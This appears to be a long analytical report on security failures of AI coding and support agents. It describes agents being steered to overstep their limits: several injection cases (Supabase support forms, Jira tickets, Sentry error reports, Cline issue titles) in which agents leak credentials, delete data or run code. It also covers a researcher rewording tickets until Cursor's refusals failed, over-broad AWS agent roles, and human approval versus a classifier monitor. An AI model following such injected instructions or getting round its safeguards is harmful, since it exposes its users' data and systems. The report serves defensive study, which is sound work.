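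In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase objects to the claim that its server bypasses row-level security. It says the rules stay fully enforced, but concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. This is technically correct, but the rules still did not protect the tokens.

The attacker needed only a public support form and an idea of what to ask for. But the attack worked only if the developer had connected the agent with the exempt key and left its write access on. Cursor normally asks before each tool call, so the developer would also have had to approve the requests or turn the prompts off.

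Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode. Willison points out that this would have blocked the leak, because the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket, but he thought the documentation should warn about prompt injection much more explicitly. Supabase itself calls injection the number one concern even in read-only mode. A read-only agent can still read private data, and if it has another tool that sends messages or opens web pages, the data can leak through that tool.

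It also matters whether the connector or the database enforces the read-only limit. Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL, since archived, was supposed to be read-only, but Datadog Security Labs found a flaw that let an agent run arbitrary database statements. A login that the database itself restricts to reading doesn't rely on the connector to block writes.

Supabase also tried to stop the model from following commands contained in query results. It wrapped the results in warnings, tested the warnings on weaker models and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice now is never to connect an agent directly to production data, and to use a development copy or anonymised data instead. That is good advice, though Supabase admits that many people who build software by prompting have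 no separate development database. By July 2026 Supabase was hosting the MCP server itself, and its setup instructions began with a recommendation to read the security guidance.

Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. Such a leak would be hard to spot, though, because the queries come from the customer's own agent with a valid key.

An agent with permission to delete data could also destroy it on an outsider's instructions. In an example the Cloud Security Alliance published in September 2026, the instruction to drop a table came from a support ticket that the agent had read several steps earlier. At Pellow, the agent that summarises customers' emails every morning would be open to both attacks if somebody had given it the superuser's login to save time.

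### A poisoned ticket on a developer's computer

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, analyses eleven attacks on agents. One begins with a ticket in Jira, which many software teams use to track their work. Zenity Labs first reported this attack in *AgentFlayer* in August 2025. Zenity sells security for AI agents.

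Many companies automatically copy customers' requests from a support system into Jira, so anyone who can email the support address can create a Jira ticket. A developer who has connected Cursor to Jira may then ask it for help with that ticket. Cursor runs on the developer's computer, where it may find credentials such as the keys to an Amazon cloud account.

In Zenity's first test, the researcher used a ticket to request secrets stored in the code repository. Cursor refused, citing security. The researcher then reworded the request to avoid the usual names for credentials, and Cursor found and disclosed a login token.

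The second test used dummy cloud keys, which the researcher had put in a folder outside the repository. Cursor refused several versions of the ticket before one worked. Cursor then found the keys and prepared to send them to an outside website. It was able to read files outside the project even though its External-File Protection setting was on.

The cloud keys apparently never left the computer. The researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking, so the final request waited for approval. Elsewhere, the same article describes auto-run as on for this test, so the exact set-up is a little unclear. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as a precondition of the attack that the developer has enabled auto-run or turned off approval for the Jira connection. Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every step is exhausting.

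Zenity reported the problem on 27 June, and Cursor replied three days later that it was a known issue. Cursor advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content and to list sensitive files for the agent to ignore. Zenity calls the ignore list a best-effort measure. Cursor also recommended the list for secrets in a repository, but the cloud keys were elsewhere on the machine. A company that copies support emails into Jira can't really follow the advice on trusted content unless it disconnects Jira from the agent or from the support system.

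*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it. In the Jira case, the operating system could restrict Cursor to its current repository. Cursor then couldn't open the folder with the keys, however persuasive the ticket was. The paper acknowledges that the right limits depend on the task, and some tasks need files outside the repository.

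The case supports this argument fairly well. The model's refusals stopped several attempts, but the researcher could keep rewriting the ticket until an attempt succeeded, and a real attacker could practise the same way on a private copy of Cursor.

They also argue for controls on where an agent can send data it has read. Another of their eleven cases shows why approval prompts don't fully provide that control. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly let a simple network command run without asking. An injection hidden in a code file used that command to send out secrets.

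In June 2026, the security vendor Tenet showed that a fake error report could make coding agents run code. The report reached the agents through Sentry, which collects errors from running software. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, Tenet said that agents at more than 100 organisations had run its harmless test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet added that malicious code could have exposed cloud keys and GitHub tokens.

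Sentry responded by filtering out the specific text Tenet had used. An attacker could presumably use different text, and Tenet says a broader fix is difficult. The figure of 100 organisations is Tenet's own, but if it is roughly right, the weakness Zenity found in a test set-up was also common in real companies a year later.

### A cloud role that covers the whole account

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs customers' agents on a platform called Bedrock AgentCore. The platform's starter toolkit simplifies setting up an agent and creates a cloud role for it if the developer doesn't supply one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that several permissions in these roles covered every resource of a given type in the customer's account, although the agent needed only its own.

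The default role let an agent read and alter the stored memory of every other AgentCore agent in the account. The agent could also start any of the others, including ones with more powerful roles, and download any of the account's container images. These images package the programs the company runs and can contain source code and configuration files.

It could also run code in every code interpreter, a separate environment that AgentCore provides for running programs. Code in an interpreter runs with the interpreter's own cloud role. An agent that may use any interpreter can therefore do whatever the most powerful one can, even though none of those permissions appear in the agent's own role.

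To reach another agent's memory, an attacker needs the memory's identifier, which is hard to guess. But Unit 42's researchers downloaded the other agent's image and found the identifier in a file inside it. With the identifier, an attacker could read that agent's conversations or plant false information in its memory.

Suppose Pellow used the toolkit to build one agent that answers visitors' questions about tent sizes and another that handles refunds. An attacker who took over the tent-size agent could read customers' conversations with the refund agent, or start it. The default role makes this first step easy, though attackers can move much further than this from one account to the next.

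Unit 42's report assumes the attacker already controls one agent, and the attack it describes doesn't depend on how they gained control. Prompt injection might not give them enough control. If the tent agent's only tool looks up sizes, an attacker can't steer it into downloading container images, however many permissions its role has. The attacker would need either an agent that can run code or make general cloud requests, or the role's temporary credentials to use directly.

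Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025 and received clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS told the researchers that the automatically created roles give agents more access than least privilege allows and that nobody should use them in production, and it added a warning to its documentation. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*, which dates Unit 42's publication to 8 April 2026, describes the problem as a failure of authorization design rather than a single bug that AWS could patch. That seems right, since every part of the platform did what the role allowed.

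AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, in place of the starter toolkit, but in April 2026 its documentation warned that the policies the new tool created were also for development and testing. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's own guide, shows developers how to limit a production agent to its own container images and to particular models.

By December 2026, the main sample role in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* no longer contained the permissions over other agents, their memories and code interpreters that Unit 42 had criticised, but it still let an agent download every container image the account held in one region. AWS advises developers on the same page to follow least privilege in production, but anyone who copies the sample and just fills in the blanks gives their agent access to all of those images.

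Warnings like these help teams that read them before launch, but a team is more likely to build a trial agent with the default role, find that it works and open it to customers without reviewing its permissions. Most of the database quickstarts that Kaya and colleagues tested gave the agent a superuser's login, which makes the same mistake easy. Unit 42 found no victims, however, and its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for finding agents with too much access.

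### Malicious code in Amazon's own extension

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to the repository for the extension that connects Amazon Q, AWS's coding assistant, to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token in the extension's build system that had broader permissions than it should have had. The pipeline then automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

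SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) recounts that a person who claimed responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they submitted a pull request on 13 July and then received administrator credentials. The altered version came out on 17 July. The attack came through an ordinary pipeline contribution, and neither account describes an agent helping the attacker get in.

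According to JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025), the code the attacker added to the extension would have started Amazon Q on the user's computer with instructions to wipe the machine and delete cloud resources. JFrog, which sells software security tools, based its account partly on 404 Media's report. The agent would have had access to any cloud login the developer had left on the machine, so the attacker could have deleted the resources without seeing a key.

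The code never ran because it contained a syntax error, so AWS says it changed nothing in any customer's systems. We can't tell whether Amazon Q would have followed the instructions, because the model never received them. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that total counts all installations since its release, not just those of the malicious version.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. Customers could not have avoided the malicious instructions by being careful about what the agent read, because the instructions came with the official software.

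### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The attack with the most victims happened a month later. Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that many businesses connect to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. The connection uses OAuth, a standard that lets one service act in another on a customer's behalf by presenting a token instead of a password. Drift holds a token for each customer's Salesforce account.

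Attackers stole those tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers used them to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though a company could have had a token stolen without losing any data.

The attackers carried out the thefts from Salesforce by presenting the Drift chat agent's tokens. They didn't write to the agent or trick its model, and the same thing could have happened if Drift had been a calendar program. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* links the thefts to a "third-party AI agent" in its headline, which describes the product correctly, but the AI played no part in the thefts from Salesforce. The case is still relevant to agents because a supplier whose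 agents connect to many companies has to hold many companies' credentials.

Google judged that the attackers' primary intent was to harvest credentials, according to ITPro's *Warning issued to Salesforce customers after hackers stole Salesloft Drift data*. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they sought AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a cloud data service. Companies sometimes paste such credentials into support cases, so a sales chat agent could expose a company's cloud account even if the agent had never held a cloud credential.

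Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce the next day, according to Field Effect, a security vendor. Salesforce then disabled its integrations with Salesloft's products. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, which gave them limited access to some Google Workspace accounts. Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that Google advised customers to treat every authentication token for Drift's integrations as compromised.

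### Steering an agent and stealing its credential

An attacker who steers an agent can only do what the agent's tools allow. If Pellow's agent can only query the bookings database, the attacker can at most make it run queries, and needs some way to see the results. The harness may block a request or require a person's approval, and the model may refuse, as Cursor did several times in Zenity's tests. The attacker also has to wait for the agent to read the message, and loses control when the session ends.

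A stolen credential has none of these limits. It works anywhere that accepts it until it expires or somebody revokes it, and the thief can use any program, at any hour, as many times as the service permits. The model's training no longer matters because the model isn't involved. The thief can still do only what the credential permits. Some services accept a credential only from certain networks or machines, but many accept it from anywhere on the internet.

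Stealing an agent's credential is much more dangerous than steering the agent when the credential is broad and the agent's tools are narrow. Suppose Pellow's email agent has only one tool, which looks up a booking by its number but logs in to the database as the superuser. An attacker who steers the agent can read bookings one at a time, while one who steals the login can drop every table. If the agent has a command line instead, steering it is nearly as dangerous as theft, because the attacker can have it run almost anything the credential permits.

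Attackers who can steer an agent often use it to steal credentials. In both the Supabase and the Jira demonstrations, the attacker used the agent to obtain tokens or keys that would then have worked without it. Limiting an agent's tools therefore can't limit the damage for long if the agent can also read credentials, because an attacker needs to steer it only once to steal them.

The owner also has to respond differently to a stolen credential than to a steered agent. If Pellow finds that somebody has been steering its agent, it can stop the agent, delete the message and check the session log to see what the agent did. A stolen credential still works after the agent is stopped. A company that removed Drift's chat window from its website in August 2025 but left the token valid would have remained exposed. Pellow would have to revoke the credential and then look for strange activity in the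 logs of the service that accepted it, because the agent's own log wouldn't show what the thief had done.

Expiry limits a theft only if the thief can't renew the credential. The Drift attackers also took refresh tokens, which a program uses to get a new access token when the old one expires. The role in Hartman's example expires after 60 seconds, so a stolen copy of its credential would be of very little use unless the thief could keep getting new copies from the agent.

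## How far can the damage from one agent spread?

An agent's blast radius is everything that one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorization is required. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines the term similarly and includes any service that will act on the agent's behalf. An agent's credential often leads to a system with credentials of its own, such as a pipeline or a server. Anyone who controls the agent's credential can then often control that system too. A warning in the prompt doesn't shrink the blast radius, because the agent can still do everything it could before.

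### Blast radius as a graph

One way to work out an agent's blast radius is to draw a graph in which each identity or asset is a node. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first can act as the second, change it or read its secrets. The blast radius of agent a is every node you can reach from it by following arrows, or R(a) = {v in V : a path leads from a to v}, where V is the set of all nodes. The search starts with the agent, adds every node one arrow away, then every node one arrow from those, and stops when a round adds nothing new.

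A standard way to measure the potential damage is to identify all the resources an identity can reach in a permission graph. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes earlier work that does this. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which evaluates agents on cloud-security investigations, argues that underestimating the damage is worse than overestimating it, because underestimates lead a security team to put off protecting the asset that matters most.

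Suppose Pellow gives a coding agent permission to edit the company's main code and nothing else. The pipeline releases every change automatically once the tests pass. With the agent, there are eight nodes:

| From | To | What the arrow permits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Repository | Change the code |
| Repository | Pipeline | Change the scripts the pipeline runs |
| Pipeline | Cloud role | Act as the role |
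| Cloud role | Website | Change the live website |
| Cloud role | Secrets store | Read the passwords in it |
| Cloud role | Database | Read customers' records |
| Website | Database | Change bookings |
| Secrets store | Database | Act as the administrator |
| Secrets store | Backups | Act as the backup account |

The first round adds the repository, the second adds the pipeline, and the third adds the cloud role. The fourth adds the website, the secrets store and the database, and the fifth adds the backups. An agent that is only allowed to edit code can therefore reach all seven other nodes.

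Removing a single arrow can make a large difference or none at all:

| Arrow removed | Nodes the agent can still reach | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 7 |
| Cloud role to database | All | 7 |
| Cloud role to secrets store | Repository, pipeline, cloud role, website, database | 5 |
| Pipeline to cloud role | Repository, pipeline | 2 |

Taking away the role's access to the database doesn't reduce the count, because the agent can still reach the database through the website or the secrets store. Without the arrow to the secrets store, the agent can still damage bookings, but Pellow can restore them from a backup. Without the arrow from the pipeline to the role, the agent can only damage code, but somebody at Pellow then has to release each change by hand.

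### Why narrow permissions add up

Each permission in the example is fairly narrow and has a sensible purpose. The agent needs to edit code, the pipeline needs to release it, and the role needs passwords to set up the website. But these permissions are checked separately. GitHub checks who may edit the code, the cloud provider checks what the role may do, and the database checks the password. The database allows a request that has the administrator's password, and it cannot detect that the chain began with an edit to a script. A list of the agent's permissions at Pellow would show only that it can edit code, even though that permission can lead to administrator access to the database.

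Goel calls this a composition risk, because each step is acceptable by itself but the combination is dangerous. He tested it with a simple agent running GPT-5.1, in a scenario where a pipeline script could send secrets to an outsider. All ten runs without safeguards were unsafe. The runs show that an agent will carry out such a chain, but they can't show how common the problem is, because there were only ten and the scenario was built to fail.

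An agent that makes a mistake is unlikely to reach Pellow's backups, since it would have to write a script to fetch a password and then use that password. But its bad edits would reach the website, because the pipeline releases them automatically. An attacker who controls the agent can look for the whole path to the backups.

The graph leaves a lot out. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) develops a more elaborate model of this kind and lists what that model omits, including time, conditional approvals and delays in revoking access. The model also gives reading a resource and deleting it the same blast radius. The Pellow count has the same problem, since it includes the database whether the agent can change a few bookings or drop every table.

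*Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (2026) suggests splitting a service into a separate node for each scope its credentials have. If Pellow splits its database into three nodes, for reading records, changing bookings and administering everything, the agent can reach nine nodes with the arrow to the secrets store and six without it. The lower count now reflects the loss of the administrator's powers.

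### Roles that lead to other roles

Some cloud roles can take on other roles, a practice known as role chaining. *CloudLens* (2024) gives an example in which a user can take on one role, which can then take on a second. The second role can attach any policy, including one that grants unrestricted permissions, to an identity. The user can therefore become an administrator, although the user's own permissions mention only the first role.

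A permission like the second role's is particularly dangerous because it lets its holder add arrows to the graph. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TAC*, reviewed more than 14,000 Amazon cloud operations and found 219 combinations of source, recipient and operations through which permissions can pass from one identity to another. They sorted these into five kinds:

| Kind | How an identity gains permissions | Combinations |
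|---|---|---|
| Request | It asks the cloud to grant more permissions | 15 |
| Delegation | It uses a go-between to have permissions granted to another identity | 149 |
| Inheritance | It links itself to an identity that has them, for example by joining a group | 6 |
| Code execution | It runs code with another identity's permissions | 42 |
| Credential takeover | It creates or resets another identity's credential | 7 |

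These numbers describe what Amazon's cloud makes possible, not how often companies leave such paths open. They do show why checking which roles an agent can take on isn't enough. If Pellow's agent is allowed to update the code of a small cloud program that sends invoices, it can run its own code with that program's permissions without taking on a role itself.

Hu and colleagues base their main example on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed the records of over 100 million customers. They say the attacker used a rented server's role to take on a second role that could read the stored data. An agent running on that server could have done the same, though none was involved in the breach.

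They also tested their detection program on two real company configurations from a cloud-security startup. The configurations averaged 204 entities, such as users, roles and services, and 1,854 permissions. Both contained a path of at least five steps to higher permissions, and the program found escalations that every existing tool in the comparison missed. The researchers picked these configurations because they were faulty, so the results aren't evidence about companies in general. Still, few people could find a five-step path by reading through that many permissions.

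The program checks only Amazon's permissions. At Pellow, it would miss the first two arrows, which are in GitHub. It might correctly report that the cloud role can reach the backups without showing that the coding agent can reach the role.

### From an issue title to thousands of downloads

Damage can also travel through the pipeline into software that other people install. This happened to Cline, the coding-agent company, in February 2026.

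On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. *Post-mortem*, Cline's own report (Rizwan, 2026), says that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue and that the agent could run shell commands. The issue's title went directly into the agent's prompt, so an outsider could put instructions there.

The agent's GitHub token could edit issues but not code. However, the agent's job shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions. An outsider who controlled the agent's job could leave altered files in the cache, and the publishing workflow would later run them with access to Cline's publishing tokens.

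Those tokens were for test versions, but they could also publish ordinary releases. The security researcher Adnan Khan explains in *Clinejection* that the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single extension. A token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and ordinary releases of its command-line program.

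Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times without getting a proper answer. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline then replaced its marketplace tokens, but for npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so Cline thought it had finished.

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working npm and marketplace credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that all the old tokens were invalid. On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used an npm token that still worked to publish an altered version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. Cline released a clean version almost eight hours later, marked the altered one as deprecated and revoked the token.

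Rizwan doesn't give a number of downloads, but *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000. Likhith works for StepSecurity, which monitors software packages and noticed the altered version after 14 minutes. The number of downloads isn't the number of people affected, because one person or automated system can download a package many times.

Version 2.3.0 contained the same program as the previous release, plus a script that installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent. Cline says OpenClaw is legitimate software and posed no security risk. Likhith, of StepSecurity, which sells protection against this sort of attack, disagrees because OpenClaw can run commands and read credentials on the user's machine. He also cites a serious flaw in OpenClaw, but it affected versions from before the end of January, and the script installed the latest one. Neither account reports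 that the attacker controlled any of the installed copies. Cline is probably right that the direct harm was small, but "no security risk" is too strong a claim about an agent that people didn't know they had installed.

The thief may have got in through an issue title, but this is not certain. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly publishing runs between 31 January and 3 February, which suggest that somebody had altered the cache. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. The Hacker News (2026), however, writes that the attack Khan had described "is exactly what happened". Rizwan explains how the attack could have worked but doesn't identify a malicious issue.

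The damage could have been much worse, because until Cline replaced the marketplace tokens, a thief could have used them to send users an altered extension, which many would have installed automatically. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations. Cline's audit found no unauthorized versions of the extension or changes to its source code.

Cline has removed the AI workflows and says any future automation of this kind will be read-only, with no shell access. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache. Releases on npm now use temporary credentials tied to a specific pipeline run, so there is no long-lived token to steal. When Cline replaces a credential, it now checks that the old one no longer works.

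### Data and backups within the same reach

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent can't reach it. Suppose Pellow has a 1% chance of losing its database in a given year and a 1% chance of losing its backups. If the two losses are independent, the chance of both is one in 10,000. If all of that risk comes from one credential that can delete both, the chance is closer to one in 100. Even with three backups, Pellow might still be in this position if they are all in the same cloud account.

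Jarmak illustrates this point with an incident that closely resembles the one at PocketOS, but says the backups could not be recovered. PocketOS did recover its data from a copy that Railway held outside the agent's reach.

An agent may also be able to reach backups indirectly. Jarmak mentions taking on a backup administrator's role, editing an access policy or finding an administrator's token. A credential that can shorten how long backups are kept is nearly as dangerous as one that can delete them. At Pellow, the agent can reach the backups with a password from the secrets store, so checking the backup account's list of users wouldn't reveal that access.

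### From one agent to another

If a second agent reads the first one's output, the graph needs another, weaker arrow, because the second agent may notice the problem or ignore the instructions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of financial trading agents, distinguishes two ways harm can spread. In the first, infection, a message causes each agent that receives it to pass it on. In the second, later agents work correctly but act on something false that a compromised agent wrote.

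Several recent experiments measured how errors spread between agents without an infection. *OrchestraBench* (2026) put an error into the first stage of a chain of Claude agents and counted how many later stages it corrupted. Across 750 runs, errors that caused no obvious failure corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage chain and 4.67 in a seven-stage one. Three of the four types in this group corrupted every later stage the researchers counted. The fourth, a vague handover of the task, sometimes corrected itself. Errors in using a tool didn't spread, because the next agent redid the calculation.

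Checking only the final result may be too late to catch an error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracked false claims through a chain of agents doing financial analysis, where each agent saw only the previous agent's text. Without any check, 60.7% of the false claims survived to the end, and a check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%. By then the agents had turned specific figures into confident prose, so the checker no longer had the details it needed to test the original claims. The researchers expect the same in other fields, but they tested only financial analysis. If Pellow's agents passed a wrong server name from one summary to the next, the last agent could look it up as long as the name was still in the text.

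Infections are harder to measure because each new agent must both accept a message and pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (2026) planted a self-spreading idea in one agent's standing instructions and let that agent talk to others. Another agent counted as infected if its own files ended up containing the idea and directions likely to make it spread the idea. The infected agents then met new ones. In the paper's example, the infection rate at the third step was about 16%. A language model decided which agents were infected, so the rate depends partly on that model's judgement.

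*AgentWorm* (2026) tested relays of up to five steps, with ten chains for each combination of conditions. Ten chains are enough to show that a relay can happen, but only roughly how often. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found that infected agents can keep spreading harm after someone has repaired the agent that started it. If an attacker had reached Pellow's email agent, the company would also have to check every agent that had read its summaries.

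Claims about outbreaks across whole networks of agents are much more speculative. They usually come from models borrowed from the study of disease. If each infected agent contacts k others and infects each with probability p, it causes k × p new infections on average, and the infection tends to grow when that number is above one. At the 16% rate in *Mind Viruses*, each agent would need to contact more than six others for the infection to grow. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses a similar method and calculates that, on a forum where every agent reads every post, that number would exceed one with more than ten agents, even for the most resistant model it considered. Its calculation covers only the early phase of spread and treats each step as independent.

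AgentWorm's projection shows how much these results depend on assumptions. The researchers chose a recovery rate of 5%, meaning that people or software clear 5% of infections in each round. If each infected agent would otherwise infect one more per round, the projection's formula settles at about 93% of all agents infected. With a recovery rate of 50%, the same formula gives zero. The experiment measured relays over at most five steps.

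*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) works through an example with a group of networked agents and a group of more isolated agents that still read some of the first group's files. With numbers invented to explain the mathematics, an infection would die out within either group alone, but the two groups reinfect each other, and each round has about 1.09 times as many infections as the last. If this is right, isolating an agent from messages won't help much when it still exchanges files with agents that read those messages.

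Agents from different companies may also exchange messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an error or compromise could then enter a company's network through a path the company can't see or control. This is plausible, but the paper offers a framework for analysing risks and doesn't measure how often this happens.

Damage can spread between agents that share a credential even if they never exchange messages. If Pellow's email and refund agents use the same database login, an attacker who steals it from one can do everything the other can do in the database. Many respondents to Baron's survey reported shared accounts, so this may be more common than infection through messages.

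An agent can instead give a helper agent a narrower credential than its own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that if permissions can only narrow at each handover, a helper's blast radius is never larger than its creator's. But narrowing limits only what the helper can do with its own permissions. If the first agent believes a false report from the helper, it can still use its broader permissions to act on that report.

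### How time to detection multiplies the damage

The graph shows how far damage can spread, but the amount of damage also depends on how long the harm continues. In the simplest case, total damage is D = r × (t_notice + t_stop), where r is the rate of harm, t_notice is the time it takes to notice the problem, and t_stop is the time it then takes to stop it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Pellow takes six bookings an hour, day and night, and the agent's latest change saves the wrong dates for every booking. Once someone notices, withdrawing the change takes 20 minutes. Pellow makes a backup every night and keeps the last 14.

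| When somebody notices | Wrong bookings | Backups made before the error |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 3 | 14 |
| After 14 hours, including one nightly backup | 86 | 13 |
| After 20 days | 2,882 | 0 |

An engineer could correct three wrong bookings over the phone. After 14 hours there are about 87, but Pellow can still compare them with a clean backup. After 20 days, every remaining backup contains some of the errors. Pellow may be able to reconstruct the correct dates from confirmation emails, as PocketOS's customers did, or it may have to ask each camper.

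In the Cline incident, the package was downloaded about 4,000 times in 7 hours and 56 minutes, or about 8.4 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 120 downloads if Cline had withdrawn the package when StepSecurity first noticed it, after 14 minutes. This rough estimate assumes that the download rate was steady and that Cline could have acted immediately on an alert from another company's monitoring system.

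Errors in systems of agents may take longer to notice because their symptoms appear far from where the errors began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the error and its first visible symptom. In 85 of the runs, the error spread from one part of the system to another, often because one agent passed a false belief to a second, which acted on it. The researchers counted steps, not minutes, and studied only failed runs, so the results don't include errors that agents caught early.

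At Pellow, the first sign of trouble might be a customer who arrives to collect a tent and finds there is no booking. The engineer on duty would probably start by checking the website, which is several steps removed from the agent that changed the code.

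## Does human approval of an agent's commands prevent harm?

Because a bad command is easiest to stop before it runs, many harnesses pause before an action that could change something, show the user the command, and wait for them to accept or refuse it. For a long time, Claude Code did this by default for every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Human approval stops some harmful commands, but in the largest test so far, people approved most of them. An automated check did far better in that test but very badly in another, where the requests were vague.

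### Why people stop reading the prompts

Suppose a Pellow engineer asks the agent to find out why the booking page is slow. Over the afternoon, the agent asks to run a test, search a log, restart her local copy of the website and so on. She accepts each request because it is harmless, and by the fortieth she is probably approving them without reading, a habit called approval fatigue. If the next command would empty a live table, she may approve that too, because its prompt will look much like the others.

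People often approved software requests without much thought before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation, and people accepted familiar-looking consent boxes out of habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

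Reading the prompt carefully doesn't always help, either. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project but the source code and its history in another, because of a project file that the prompt doesn't show.

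Many users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports had both problems).

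### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Most of the numbers on approval fatigue come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run longer without interruption. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 97% of commands were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Testing whether reviewers notice danger requires planting a dangerous command and seeing whether they approve it.

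Anthropic tested whether people would approve a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study, and they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a "clearly dangerous" command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing, since only the text had changed.

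The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the commands through auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and refused only 6 of those it allowed.

These counts also show what would have happened with both checks in place. People and auto mode both stopped 137 commands (143 minus 6), so 110 of the 1,053 got past both. Per 1,000 dangerous commands, the results are:

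| Check | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 136 | 864 |
| A person early in a session | about 170 | about 830 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | about 50 | about 950 |
| Auto mode | 890 | 110 |
| Auto mode and a person | 896 | 104 |

Adding a tired person to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands per 1,000. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better, or might do worse if she assumed auto mode had already caught anything serious.

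The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the test has weaknesses. The participants, whom Anthropic calls professional testers and a chart caption labels developers, had no data of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic describes the dangerous commands only as "clearly dangerous" and doesn't list them or say how many different ones it used, so the 89% could rest on a small number of them. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands each side refused in this test. The fall from 17% to 5% might partly reflect which participants got that far, because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

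Two smaller studies suggest that people do better when they have reason to expect trouble. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and volunteers with a conventional prompt refused 45% of those. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant, and those asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the ones that went beyond their request. Seven of the 18 actions should have been refused. The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison with Anthropic's test, but dangerous commands are rare in real work, and Anthropic's test came closest to matching that rarity.

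Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

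### The remaining 11%

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. He thinks auto mode is better, but points out that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands.

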